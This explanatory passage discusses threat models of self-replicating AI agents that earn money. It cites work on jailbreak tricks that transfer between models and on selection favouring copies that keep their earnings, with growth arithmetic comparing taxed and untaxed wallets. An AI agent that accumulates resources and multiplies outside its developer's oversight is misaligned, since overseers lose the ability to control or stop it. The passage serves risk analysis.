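The copies might also share their most serious weaknesses. Allen and colleagues observe that tricks for getting past one model's safeguards often work on others, and that AI agents seem to be less varied than people. A scam that emptied one copy's wallet would probably work on the others, and a platform that could recognise one copy could block many of them.

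Selection could still matter even if it never made agents more skilful, because it would favour agents that kept their earnings. Qu and colleagues consider three ways to handle the money: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus. If a developer takes half of a $100 surplus, the number of agents doubles every six months instead of every three. If there is enough work for all of them, one agent that pays the developer becomes 16 in two years, while one that pays nobody becomes 256.

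Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed wallets to appear first, since those pay the developer. The faster-growing kind would need a developer willing to give up that income, perhaps as an experiment or out of malice, and to fund the first agent until it could support itself.
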